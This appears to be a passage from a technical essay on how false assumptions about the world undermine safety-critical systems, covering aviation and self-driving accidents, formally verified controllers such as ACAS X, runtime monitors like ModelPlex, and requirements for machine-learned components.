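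| Case | False statement | Subject | What else went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | An aircraft on the runway compresses both shock absorbers | Physics | Crew decisions, manual, delayed wind data |
| Ariane 501 | The horizontal bias fits into 16 bits | Operating conditions | Tests and reviews, shutdown rule |
| 737 MAX | Pilots will quickly recognise and stop an unwanted movement | People | Single sensor, maintenance, manuals, training |
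| Cruise | After a reported side impact, nobody is under the car | Equipment, if the detector counts as part of the world | Collision detection, if it is part of the machine |
| Waymo | Staff will answer a request promptly | People, in unusual operating conditions | Staffing, late withdrawal of the cars |

The subjects overlap. The statement about the shock absorbers is about physics, but it holds for an ordinary landing on a dry runway at normal speed, so one could equally say that the designers were wrong about the conditions in which people would land the aircraft. Almost any false assumption can be rephrased as a true statement with a condition missing.

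Sorting the assumptions is still useful because different kinds have to be checked in different ways. An engineer can calculate the load on a landing gear leg from the aircraft's speed and weight, but has to put pilots in a simulator with all the alarms on to measure how long a frightened pilot takes to find the right switch.

Assumptions about operating conditions need rechecking whenever the conditions change. Engineers reused Ariane 4's software in a faster rocket, and Waymo used its checks in a much larger fleet. Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds, with authority to move the tail by 0.6 degrees, and then extended it to low speeds with up to 2.5 degrees. In all three cases, engineers had better grounds for the assumption when they first made it than when it failed. Repeating obstacle analysis after the change could have led them to question it.

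None of the five accidents is a pure case of correct software and an otherwise sound argument with one false premise. The software in the Warsaw accident comes closest to fitting this description, but investigators blamed the crew. The causes investigators name also depend on how far back they look. Nancy Leveson of MIT, who studies accidents, looks beyond technical causes to factors such as poor communication and ineffective safety programmes.

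### How common such errors are

Teachers and writers pick accidents that make the point, so these five well-known cases cannot show how often false assumptions cause failures. Jackson thinks most failures of critical systems do not come from programs breaking their specifications. The closest thing to a count that bears on this is in *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (1993), by Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Lutz examined the errors that engineers found during integration and system testing of two spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. She classified 87 of Voyager's errors and 122 of Galileo's as safety-related because they could have had significant or catastrophic effects.

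These errors arose most often because the documented requirements differed from what the system needed to work, or because developers misunderstood how the software connected to the rest of the spacecraft. About half of the functional faults, 52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo, were behavioural, meaning that the software did the wrong thing rather than omitting an operation or using a wrong limit.

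This supports Jackson's opinion only indirectly. By the time of system testing, programmers had already tested their own modules and removed many simple coding errors, so the remaining errors would tend to involve requirements and interfaces. Lutz also did not count false domain assumptions separately. A misunderstood interface often amounts to a false statement in W about a piece of equipment, while a gap in the documented requirements may be a mistake in R, S or W. The engineers found all these errors before launch, so the study shows which mistakes people make but not which ones cause accidents.

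Lutz and Mikulski later studied changes to the software requirements of seven spacecraft that resulted from problems in flight, in *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*. They unexpectedly found that the changes were rarely due to errors in earlier requirements. Engineers mostly added new requirements to handle rare events or to compensate for hardware that had failed or turned out to be limited.

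In the framework's terms, the old specification had been adequate for a world with working hardware and without those events, but the spacecraft were no longer in that world. The study was small, and spacecraft are an unusual case because nobody can repair their hardware, so the software has to compensate. But the finding fits the accidents better than the idea of a plain mistake does. Lutz and Mikulski's *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* concludes that people keep learning the requirements of complicated embedded systems after deployment.

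## What verified controllers assume about the physical world

Engineers can prove that a controller meets a requirement about the world, for example that a car stops before it hits an obstacle. The theorem must include a mathematical model of the car as well as the program. The model is part of W, so the theorem applies to a real car only if the model is true of that car.

### A car that brakes in time

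Suppose that a car is travelling at speed v when its controller applies the brakes, and that the brakes reduce its speed by B metres per second every second. The car stops after v/B seconds. Its average speed during that time is v/2, so it travels

v/2 × v/B = v²/2B

A controller that always starts braking while the obstacle is at least v²/2B away therefore stops the car in time. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with B = 8, this distance is 25 metres.

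On a wet road the same brakes may give only B = 4, and the car needs 50 metres. A controller that relies on B = 8 may still wait until the obstacle is 25 metres away. The car is then moving at

√(20² − 2 × 4 × 25) ≈ 14 metres per second

when it hits the obstacle. The theorem is still true, because it covers only cars whose brakes give 8.

A more realistic model has more assumptions. Suppose the controller checks the distance only every ε seconds, and the car may accelerate by up to A between checks. The safe distance is then

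vε + Aε²/2 + (v + Aε)²/2B

With A = 2 and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 27.5 metres on a dry road. Somebody has to measure A on the engine, ε on the computer and B on the brakes, tyres and road. B might be only 1 on ice, but a car that always allowed for this would brake 200 metres before every obstacle, even on a dry road.

### Programs and differential equations in one model

A *hybrid system* is a model that combines the separate steps of a program with quantities that change continuously, such as speed. *Differential dynamic logic*, which André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University developed, is a language for theorems about such systems, and KeYmaera and its successor KeYmaera X are programs that check the proofs. In this language, the braking theorem is roughly

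d ≥ v²/2B → [d′ = −v, v′ = −B & v ≥ 0] d ≥ 0

where d is the distance to the obstacle and B is positive. The expression in square brackets describes the motion: the distance shrinks at the speed of the car, and the speed falls at the rate B. The condition after the & ends the motion when the car stops, so that it does not start to reverse. The whole formula means that if the distance is large enough at the start, it never falls below zero, however long the motion lasts.

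The proof uses the safety margin, d − v²/2B. While the car brakes, v falls at the rate B, so d and v²/2B both fall at the rate v and the margin stays constant. Therefore d remains at least v²/2B, which is never negative. If the car actually decelerates at 4 m/s² but the margin assumes B = 8 m/s², the margin shrinks by half a metre for every metre travelled.

The assumption about the brakes is the equation v′ = −B. Conditions such as v ≥ 0 are also assumptions about the world, because the theorem does not cover motion that violates them. If these conditions contradicted one another, the theorem would hold vacuously.

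### Two aircraft on straight paths

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to succeed TCAS, the collision avoidance system on today's large passenger aircraft. ACAS X advises a pilot to climb, descend or limit vertical speed when another aircraft, the *intruder*, comes too close. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) worked with its developers to find out when this advice is safe. Their requirement is that the two aircraft are never within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time. No system can always guarantee this, since the aircraft may already be too close to avoid each other.

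For each type of advice, the researchers worked out a *safe region*, a set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advice will keep clear of the intruder. The regions depend on these assumptions:

| Part of the world | Assumption | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | ACAS X knows the positions and velocities of both aircraft exactly | Measurement errors |
| Intruder | It keeps a constant speed and direction, including its rate of climb | It turns, levels off or follows advice from its own avoidance system |
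| Pilot's aircraft | It does not turn or change its horizontal speed | The pilot turns |
| Pilot | She starts to comply within 5 seconds, with at least a quarter of the acceleration of gravity | She is slower or gentler, or ignores the advice |

The time needed to separate two aircraft depends heavily on the pilot. Suppose both are flying level at the same height and one is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. A pilot who reacts at once, with the minimum acceleration, gains 100 feet in under 6 seconds. But the model allows any vertical acceleration up to a third of gravity during the 5 seconds before she complies. If she accelerates downward at that limit for all 5 seconds, she needs about 30 seconds from the start to get 100 feet above the intruder.

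Jeannin and colleagues then proved in KeYmaera that the aircraft never come too close if they start in a safe region and the system issues new advice only when it is safe. The model always lets the system keep its current advice, so it cannot get stuck. The pilot may choose any acceleration that complies with the advice, but the model does not cover pilots who ignore it. The assumption that pilots comply is an expectation, and pilots have not always met it. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after an air traffic controller and TCAS gave conflicting instructions and one crew obeyed the controller.

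### Where the real advice differed

The theorem covers an idealised system that checks every new piece of advice against a safe region. The real ACAS X takes its advice from a table of scores. A computer produced the table by optimising against a model of how likely aircraft are to climb, descend or turn, with a large penalty for near collisions and a small one for disturbing the pilot. So the researchers compared the table with the safe regions at all 648.6 billion points where it stores scores.

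With a reaction time of 3 seconds, the advice failed the safety condition at 15.2 billion points (2.3%) where some other advice would have passed. The other 97.7% include points where no advice passed, so the advice was not necessarily safe at all of them.

*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which a pilot's aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute. The intruder is 600 feet higher and 4,000 feet away, descending at 1,500 feet per minute, and the horizontal gap closes at 200 feet per second. If neither pilot acts, the aircraft pass each other after 20 seconds, more than 500 feet apart vertically. The ACAS X table advises the pilot not to climb. If she complies at once, her aircraft rises about 70 feet while levelling off, and the intruder descends to about 100 feet above her original height. They pass about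 30 feet apart vertically, unless ACAS X corrects its advice in time. The developers had already found this behaviour in simulations and were changing the system.

Many of the other disagreements were less serious. ACAS X often waits before giving disruptive advice, whereas under the first safe regions, advice counted as safe only if the pilot could follow it forever without danger. The 2016 paper therefore also counts advice as safe if the system can still correct it later. This reduced the number of disagreements from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed reaction times and accelerations.

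Even these disagreements do not prove that the table is wrong, because the theorem and the table are based on different versions of W. The intruder keeps its rate of climb or descent in the theorem but may change it in the table's model, and Jeannin and colleagues concede that aircraft descending quickly may be more likely to level off than to continue. They also checked only the stored points, although in flight ACAS X calculates scores for the situations between them, and left out its adjustments for nearby ground and for coordinating with other aircraft.

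Later researchers have weakened W or made the proofs less work. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) treats the encounter as a game in which the intruder's pilot makes her own decisions, though both pilots still follow the advice. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) puts the human work on the original proof at hundreds of hours and derives the regions automatically. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) covers how to reuse proofs after engineers rewrite a model. It uses the ACAS X theorem as an example, and the theorem still assumes that the aircraft start in a safe region.

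### Contracts between components

The components of a flight control system rely on one another. An *assume–guarantee contract* states what a component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs, so one component's guarantee can justify another's assumption. *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System* (Backes, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) presents such contracts for a NASA design in which four identical computers control a simulated airliner.

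Their tool, AGREE, has to show that each component's assumptions follow from the other components' guarantees and the assumptions about the whole system, and that all the guarantees together imply the system's guarantee. A careless version of this reasoning can be circular. If two components feed each other, and each guarantees a positive output when its input is positive, each guarantee would justify the other's assumption, although nothing makes either number positive in the first place. AGREE prevents this by ordering the components so that each can rely on the current outputs only of those before it. No component can guarantee the assumptions about the sensors' surroundings or the pilot, so these remain in W.

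The top-level requirement, that the system "shall detect and mitigate" faults, is too vague to prove. A more detailed one demanded a certain score on the Cooper–Harper scale, which test pilots use to rate how easy an aircraft is to fly. Backes and colleagues replaced these with two conditions on signals. The average of the four signals to each actuator must stay within limits, and a failed signal must not become valid again. When some computers fail, the others increase their signals to compensate, so if two are still working, each sends a signal twice as large. The tool proved both conditions from the four computers' contracts in 7 seconds. But the researchers claim only that the conditions are necessary for good handling, so the aircraft could meet them and still be hard to fly.

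The contracts also contained a contradiction that neither the engineers who wrote the requirements nor those who formalised them had noticed. One requirement set the factor for a signal to 0 after an actuator command had failed, and another set it to 1 after the data link between the computers had failed, so no program could comply if both happened. The contract was still consistent, since the two failures need not happen together. AGREE found the problem with a stricter test, which, like the reference model's relative consistency, requires a possible response to every input that the assumptions allow. The designers then gave the first requirement priority.

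Gacek, Katis and colleagues, who developed this test, report a similar conflict in the same component in *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (2015) and propose a different repair. In their version, the factor should be 0 when the data link reports that the component has failed, and 1 when the link itself has failed. They suggest assuming that a failed link never makes such a report. This removes the contradiction, but it adds to W a claim about how broken equipment behaves, which a rule about priority does not need.

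Gacek and colleagues built the test after a classroom exercise in which six teams of students wrote contracts for a microwave oven. All the teams proved the required safety properties, but only one wrote component requirements that anybody could implement. One of the other teams required the remaining time to fall during cooking and to stay the same while the keypad was enabled and nobody pressed a button. Another team's contract lacked the assumption that the keypad is disabled during cooking.

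Backes and colleagues report that when the program and a requirement conflicted in the NASA study, the experts often decided that the program was right and changed the requirement. For example, when two sensors disagreed, one requirement called for the value from a third source, but the program averaged that value with the value from whichever sensor agreed with it. The experts may have been right each time, but meeting a requirement that engineers rewrote to match the program is weaker evidence that the program does what people need.

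### Requirements restated for a checker

ROSACE is a public test case in which flight control software controls an aircraft's altitude, vertical speed and airspeed. In *Formal Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Extension of the ROSACE Flight Controller*, Bozzano, Fall and colleagues (2026) added sensor faults to it. They did not use contracts, but they also had to restate the requirements before a tool could check them.

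The original requirements compare the aircraft's response with the value at which it finally settles, which is not available in advance to a program monitoring the flight. Bozzano and colleagues therefore use the commanded value instead, and express the tolerance as a fraction of the commanded change. When the autopilot commands a climb at 2.5 metres per second from level flight, the vertical speed must come within 5% of that value (0.125 metres per second) after at most 10 seconds and stay there.

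This change can also loosen the requirements, although they say it only makes them stricter. Suppose the vertical speed is 2.6 after 11 seconds and finally settles at 2.4. Both values are within 0.125 of 2.5, so the response passes the new requirement. But 2.6 is more than 5% away from 2.4, so the response fails the original one.

The team used a model checker to generate combinations of faults and then simulated each one. Simulation can show that a requirement fails, but it does not prove that the requirement holds in cases nobody simulated. With a typical error of 0.13 metres per second in the measured vertical speed, the controller met all four requirements. When the error was about three times as large, the vertical speed no longer settled within its tolerance.

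The researchers then installed three copies of each sensor and a *voter*, which uses the average of two readings if only those two agree. With one faulty copy of each sensor, the controller met all its requirements again. W no longer has to include the assumption that every sensor is accurate, only that at most one of the three copies of each sensor is faulty. If two copies drift in the same way, for instance because ice covers both, the voter averages their readings and ignores the correct one.

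### How wrong the assumptions may be

For the braking car, an engineer can calculate how far W may be from the truth. If the controller starts braking 40 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second, the car stops in time as long as the brakes give at least

20² ÷ (2 × 40) = 5 metres per second squared

The designers may have assumed 8, so the controller tolerates a loss of three-eighths of the braking.

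Meira-Góes, Kang and colleagues (2021) calculate something similar for discrete-state models in *On tolerance of discrete systems with respect to transition perturbations*. In their example, a drone observes a building while a guard drone circles it, and the two must never be in the same place. The observer can be in five locations and the guard in four, which gives 20 states. W includes the assumption that the guard always moves clockwise.

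The observer has five actions, so there are 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 conceivable transitions (combinations of a state, an action and the next state). W allows only 60 of them. The researchers add transitions to the model and look for the largest set that the controller *tolerates*, meaning that the drones still never meet. If the controller never chooses an action that could lead to a meeting under W, there is a single largest set, and a program can find it by working out which states the drones can reach.

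One controller keeps the observer where the guard never goes. It tolerates 1,936 of the 2,000 transitions, including any change in the guard's speed or direction. The other 64 lead from one of the 16 safe states to one of the 4 in which the drones meet, for example because the wind blows the observer into the guard. A riskier controller also flies the observer round the building. It has one extra action in each of two states, and each extra action could lead to any of the 4 meeting states, so it tolerates eight fewer transitions.

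The excluded transitions are obstacles in van Lamsweerde and Letier's sense, and the list is complete for the chosen states and actions. It cannot include a second guard, because no state in the model describes one. The numbers don't measure likelihood, and one of the eight extra obstacles might be the most common event in practice. The most tolerant controller need not be the best, since a controller that never does anything tolerates all 2,000. With ten locations and three guards, the researchers' program ran out of memory.

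Kang, Meira-Góes and three colleagues developed the idea further in *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023), whose examples include a radiotherapy machine's controls and an infusion pump. Kang's group has since extended the idea to learned controllers.

### Bugs found in verified software

Physical controllers are not the only verified systems that depend on their surroundings. A distributed system, in which several computers cooperate over a network, relies on assumptions about the network, disks and operating systems. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three such systems with machine-checked proofs in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). Through code review and testing, they found 16 bugs:

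| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Unproven code that connects the proven part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |
| Proven implementation of the protocol | 0 |

In one system, the proof assumed that the network never delivers the same message twice, but the connecting code used UDP, a messaging protocol that can deliver duplicates. Some of the bugs could crash servers or return wrong results to users.

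This agrees with Paulson's conclusion that people do not find bugs in verified code, although three systems are again a small sample. *Specifying Paxos for System Builders* (2026), a paper about a method for getting computers to agree, says the bugs were in the formal specifications and proofs, not in the original protocols. It is right that none were in the protocols, but only 5 of the 16 bugs were in the specifications or the tools.

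*Specula* (2026) describes a tool that builds formal models from the code of existing systems and searches them for errors in the systems' core logic, the part that proofs cover. The tool found 249 bugs in 48 systems, 200 of them by model checking. Developers had received reports of 89 of these and confirmed 68. The two studies looked for different kinds of bug in different ways, so comparing their totals does not show how many bugs a proof prevents. *Specula* also does not examine where bugs remain once a system has a proof.

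Fonseca and colleagues used their findings to build tests for the boundary between proven and unproven code. The tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs, but the team designed them after finding those bugs, so the result is not evidence of how many unknown bugs the tests would find in another system.

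## Checking assumptions while the system runs

Engineers usually question W before a system goes into use, but an assumption that was true then can become false later, as Waymo's did when its fleet grew. In 1995 Stephen Fickas and Martin Feather proposed *requirements monitoring*, in which developers add code that collects evidence while the system runs. The evidence helps show whether the system still meets its requirements and whether its surroundings are still what the designers expected.

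One of their examples was a licence server, a program that shares a limited number of software licences among people on a network. Suppose a firm has 60 engineers and buys 20 licences, assuming that no more than 20 engineers ever need the software at once. When a 21st engineer requests a licence, the server refuses, as its specification requires, and she cannot work. The server can also count its refusals, though the count leaves out any engineer who has given up asking. If refusals rise from two a month to forty, the firm learns that its assumption is false and can buy more licences.

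### From an assumption to an alarm

The patient monitor relies on a nurse being close enough to hear the buzzer. To check this in operation, the hospital would have to go through four steps:

1. *Choose the assumption.* The one about the nurse is a good candidate, because people come and go and a patient may die if it is false.
2. *Express it in quantities the system can observe.* The machine cannot observe the nurse. The hospital can put a button beside each bed and ask nurses to press it when they arrive. The assumption then becomes "somebody presses the button within 60 seconds of the buzzer".
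3. *Detect a violation.* Sixty seconds pass and nobody has pressed the button.
4. *Adapt.* The machine can switch to a different specification and sound the buzzer on the next ward too. The hospital can weaken the requirement and accept a slower response at night. Or the machine can hand over to a fallback by calling the resuscitation team.

The second step changes the assumption to one about the button, that it is pressed when a nurse reaches the patient and not otherwise. A nurse who runs to the patient and forgets the button sets off a needless call, and if a visitor leans on the button, the machine gets no sign that nobody came. The machine also can't detect that the station is empty until a heart has stopped. An hourly test of the buzzer would reveal this sooner, but nurses who hear 24 tests a day may become slower to respond to a real alarm.

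### Requirements that can bend

Before a system can weaken a requirement while it runs, somebody has to decide how far it may go. *RELAX* (Whittle, Sawyer and colleagues, 2010) describes a language for this and illustrates it with smart homes, including one that assists its resident. Analysts mark the requirements that may be weakened and replace a fixed limit with a phrase such as "as early as possible". For each one they also record what is uncertain in the environment, what the system can measure, and how the measurements relate to the environment, which is a domain assumption.

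The phrases get their exact meaning from *fuzzy logic*, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. Suppose the hospital wants a nurse at the bed within 60 seconds but will tolerate some delay. It could count an arrival within 60 seconds as 1 and an arrival after 180 seconds or more as 0, with the degree falling linearly in between. A nurse who takes 90 seconds then satisfies the requirement to degree 0.75.

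This number describes one slow visit and is not a probability. A ward where nurses answer 75% of calls and ignore the rest has the same number but is far more dangerous.

Changing a requirement while the system runs also makes monitoring harder. If the limit goes from 60 to 120 seconds when the buzzer has already been sounding for 50, the monitor should apply the new limit and still count those 50 seconds. *Runtime Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems with Changing Requirements* addresses this problem.

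### Counting obstacles

In obstacle analysis, experts estimate how often each obstacle will occur, and an analyst uses these estimates to work out how often the top goal will fail. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde (2017), in *Runtime Monitoring and Resolution of Probabilistic Obstacles to System Goals*, replace the estimates with counts from the running system. When a goal is met less often than required, their program switches to other countermeasures that analysts worked out beforehand.

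The program starts a new check at every observation and ends each check once it can determine whether the obstacle occurred. For each system state in which checks began, it calculates the proportion of finished checks in which the obstacle occurred, and it takes the highest proportion as the obstacle's rate. It then calculates the top goal's rate in the same way as it does with estimates.

More countermeasures are not always better. In one flood detection example, the system must meet its main goal 80% of the time, but with no countermeasures it does so only 52% of the time. The lowest-cost option that meets the requirement has a cost of 2 and reaches 81%, while one combination with a cost of 4 reaches only 77%.

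They tested the method on ambulance dispatching software for Brussels, with a simulator playing the crews and the traffic:

| Situation | What the monitors found | What the program changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rush hour | More ambulances stuck in traffic | It gave their incidents to other ambulances, and allowed more time for the journey to hospital |
| Daytime | Too many crews sent straight from one incident to the next, now that the required rate was 80% instead of 50% | It chose ambulances waiting at their stations first |
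| Late night | Crews forgetting to press the buttons that report their status | It reported their status automatically |

In each case, the rate at which the goal was met rose back above the required level. The rush-hour result is partly a matter of definition, because allowing more time for the journey doesn't change the software or get anyone to hospital sooner. The researchers also wrote the simulator, so the test shows only that the program reacts correctly to obstacles they had already thought of. The program has no countermeasure for an obstacle missing from the model, and the researchers leave finding new obstacles to future work.

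Estimating an obstacle's rate by counting also takes time. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde warn that adapting on too few observations can make a system worse. In one of their illustrations, the estimated rate is 100% after the first finished check and 50% five observations later. Measuring a rate of about 5% to within one percentage point takes roughly 1,800 observations. Brussels has about 250 ambulance incidents a day, so for an obstacle that can occur once per incident this would take about a week, which is too slow for adapting to rush-hour conditions.

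### Comparing the world with the verified model

A verified controller allows a more exact check, because its proof already contains a model of the world. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method for generating a program that compares this model with the world while the system runs.

A program that controls a car cannot just monitor the requirement itself, such as "the car has not hit anything", because once it detects a collision it cannot go back and try something else. Its monitor has to raise the alarm while there is still room to stop. Software without a physical side can sometimes monitor the requirement directly and stop when it detects an error.

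For the braking car, ModelPlex would work like this:

1. *Prove the model safe.* Suppose the model says that the brakes slow the car by between 8 and 10 metres per second every second, and that the controller checks its sensors every 0.1 seconds. The proof covers every run of the model.
2. *Ask when a change fits the model.* The monitor needs a condition on two successive states, which is true when at least one run of the model leads from the first to the second. In the notation of differential dynamic logic this is ⟨α⟩(x = x⁺), where α is the model, x the old state and x⁺ the new one. Square brackets would mean "every run", and the angle brackets mean "some run".
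3. *Reduce the condition to arithmetic.* The proof tool KeYmaera X does this before the car leaves the factory, and proves that the result is right. For the speed during braking, the condition becomes v − 1 ≤ v⁺ ≤ v − 0.8.
4. *Put in the measurements.* If the speed was 20 and is now 19.1, the change fits. If it is now 19.6, no run of the model could have produced it.
5. *Act on a mismatch.* The proof no longer applies, so the system replaces the controller's commands with a fallback that the model allows.

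The name comes from Simplex, an older design in which a simple, trusted controller takes over from a complicated one when necessary. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which applies the method to a safety model for self-driving cars, describes the result as a proof completed while the system runs. The general part is finished in advance, and the measurements supply the rest.

Slides by Mitsch and Platzer distinguish three monitors by what they check:

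| Monitor | What it checks | When |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The model allows the command that the program has chosen | Before the brakes or engine receive it |
| Model | The model allows the change that the sensors have just measured | After the change |
| Prediction | The system will stay safe until the next check, even if it deviates from the model by a limited amount | Before the command takes effect |

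The controller monitor allows the most complete recovery, since the system can throw away a bad command before it does anything.

### What a passed check guarantees

If the car started in a state that the proof covers and every check has passed, the car is safe now. It will remain safe as long as it keeps behaving as the model allows. A check passed on a dry road can't be used to predict how the brakes will perform on a wet road a minute later.

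This guarantee holds only if the sensors work, the quantities modeled as constant stay constant, and the model includes everything that matters. A monitor for an encounter between two aircraft, for example, has no variable for a third.

*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) deals with sensors that are inexact but not broken. It assumes that a reading is never wrong by more than a known amount, which engineers can try to ensure by comparing several sensors. The monitor checks whether at least one set of possible true values within that error would fit the model. The controller must be more cautious and choose commands that are safe for every set of true values its readings allow.

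A check that compares only successive readings can miss a slow change. In one example, the model assumes that another aircraft flies at constant speed, and the sensor may be wrong by 0.1 in either direction. Two readings of the same speed can therefore differ by up to 0.2. If the readings are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, every successive pair passes the check, although the aircraft is speeding up.

Mitsch and Platzer address this by keeping a range of possible true speeds and narrowing it with each reading. The first reading allows speeds from 0.4 to 0.6, and the fourth allows 0.7 to 0.9. No constant speed is in both ranges, so the monitor raises the alarm at the fourth reading. It doesn't need to store past readings, because the range summarises them.

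The checks still depend on the assumption about the sensor, however. If the sensor drifts upwards while the aircraft keeps a constant speed, the readings and the alarm are the same as if the aircraft had sped up. If the aircraft speeds up and a faulty sensor goes on reporting 0.5, every check passes. A second sensor helps only if the same fault does not affect both.

Checking a hidden assumption can introduce new ones. To find out whether a quiet chest means a stopped heart, the hospital could add a clip that measures the pulse in a finger. It would then depend on the clip staying on and the patient's hands being warm enough. These assumptions are better than the original one because a noisy ventilator does not affect them, but somebody still has to write them down and question them.

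### Combining several monitors

Some monitors can give only a degree of confidence that an assumption holds. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) shows how to combine several of these confidence values into a single probability that a verified system is currently safe. The paper studies systems with neural network controllers, but its method concerns the assumptions of the proof.

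The first step is to verify the system under explicit assumptions and write down which combination of them is enough for safety. The next is to build a monitor for each assumption and *calibrate* it, so that when it reports 80%, the assumption holds about 80% of the time. The last step combines the reports. For example, if safety needs two assumptions to hold and their monitors report 90% and 80%, multiplying gives 72%.

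Multiplying the probabilities that each assumption holds is correct only if the assumptions are independent. Ruchkin and colleagues consider independence a cautious simplification unless the assumptions share a cause of failure, but whether it gives too low or too high a figure depends on how the argument uses them. Suppose two assumptions each hold 90% of the time and always fail together. If safety needs both, the true figure is 90%, and the product, 81%, errs on the side of caution. If either is enough, as with two redundant sensors that ice blocks at the same time, the true figure is still 90%, but assuming independence gives 99%, which overstates safety.

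The method was tested on two simulated systems. One was a weak car that had to rock back and forth to get up a hill within a time limit, and in some runs the hill was steeper than the proof assumed. The other was an underwater vehicle that had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline, and in a third of the runs a fin got stuck. The table shows how well the monitors separated safe moments from unsafe ones, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1.

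| Monitor | Car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| First assumption only (the system's state is one that the proof covers) | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Second assumption only (the system moves as the model says) | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Product of the two | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The product was better than either monitor alone, though only slightly for the underwater vehicle. Its confidence differed from the actual frequency of safe outcomes by an average of 13 percentage points for the car and 11 for the underwater vehicle. These errors are too large for a system that must almost never fail, and Ruchkin and colleagues suggest treating such figures as an early warning rather than a conclusive judgment on safety.

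Part of the error arises because a false assumption does not always lead to an accident. When an assumption was false, the car still reached the top in time in 18% of cases, and the underwater vehicle stayed in range in 6%. In these cases, a monitor can correctly detect that the assumption is false but still predict the wrong outcome.

### False alarms and late ones

Ruchkin and colleagues also calibrated their monitors to avoid overconfidence. For the underwater vehicle, the product no longer overstated the chance of safety at any level of confidence, but its average error rose from 11 to 31 percentage points because it now reported danger in many safe situations. For the car, the worst overstatement stayed at about 18 points. The second monitor had become more cautious on average, but less so when it reported 90% or more.

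They regard a false alarm as safe and a missed alarm as unsafe, but whether a false alarm is safe depends on what the system does in response. Suppose a car's monitor runs ten checks a second and wrongly raises the alarm once in a million checks. That is one false alarm in about 28 hours of driving, or 360 a day for a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive for ten hours. If every alarm stops a car in traffic, the false alarms themselves create danger. Waymo's taxis waited for staff at dark junctions as a precaution, and some of them blocked emergency crews.

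Designers can reduce false alarms by proving safety under weaker assumptions. If the proof assumed perfect sensors, the monitor would raise the alarm almost constantly. However, weaker assumptions make the proof harder and may require the controller to keep longer distances.

A correct alarm can also come too late. Suppose the car from the ModelPlex example starts braking at 20 metres per second, 27.5 metres before an obstacle, on a wet road where the brakes slow it by only 4 metres per second squared. The model monitor detects the violation after a tenth of a second, when the car has about 25.5 metres left and needs 48 to stop. The fallback would be to brake, which the car is already doing, so it hits the obstacle at about 13 metres per second. Mitsch and Platzer prove that a fallback can recover from a violation of the model if it acts from the moment the violation begins, but a monitor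 can detect a violation only from its effects.

An earlier warning of a slippery road has to come from something other than emergency braking. Gentle braking will not provide it, because it needs little grip and works almost as well on a wet road as on a dry one. The car could measure rain and temperature and keep a longer distance when they suggest the road is slippery. This relies on an assumption about how weather affects grip, which is wrong when there is oil on a dry road.

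The fallback relies on assumptions too. The designers of the Cruise car in San Francisco had intended pulling over to be the safe response to a collision, but the car did so with a woman underneath it.

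## Requirements for systems with learned components

Engineers wrote the rules for the braking car's controller, so a proof about the controller can start from those rules. Developers of a program that learns to recognise pedestrians from labelled images choose the examples and a measure of success instead of writing the rules.

Vogelsang and Borg (2019), in *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, interviewed four data scientists about how they decide what a machine learning system should do. They found that performance targets largely take the place of functional requirements. One interviewee said that customers do not understand the performance measures, and another showed how accuracy can mislead. If 10% of the records in a database contain errors, a program that always answers "no error" is right 90% of the time but finds none of the errors.

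### What takes the place of S

Developers might write that "the program detects 95% of the pedestrians in front of the car". By Jackson and Zave's rules this is not a specification, because it mentions pedestrians and the machine receives only images. It also combines a claim about the program with a claim in W about how often different situations will occur. If the program detects 99% of pedestrians by day and 79% by night, it detects 95% overall when a fifth of them appear at night, but 89% when half of them do.

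The trained program cannot take the place of S either, because nobody can use its numerical parameters to show that pedestrians will be safe. The marked images also contain assumptions. If few of the people in them are children, the program may recognise children poorly, even though nobody decided that children are rare on roads or wrote this into W. Vogelsang and Borg suggest that requirements for data may form a new class. One such requirement could be that at least a tenth of the marked pedestrians are children, which a traffic planner could dispute without looking at the images.

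### Proofs about a network's numbers

ACAS Xu is the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, and it advises turns instead of climbs and descents. Its table of scores took up more than 2 gigabytes, so engineers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate it in less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

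*Reluplex* (2017) presents a program that can prove statements about these networks. One of the ten it tried applies when the input numbers lie in these ranges:

- the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and almost straight ahead
- it is flying almost directly towards the aircraft
- the aircraft's speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's at least 960

The score for "clear of conflict" must then not be the lowest.

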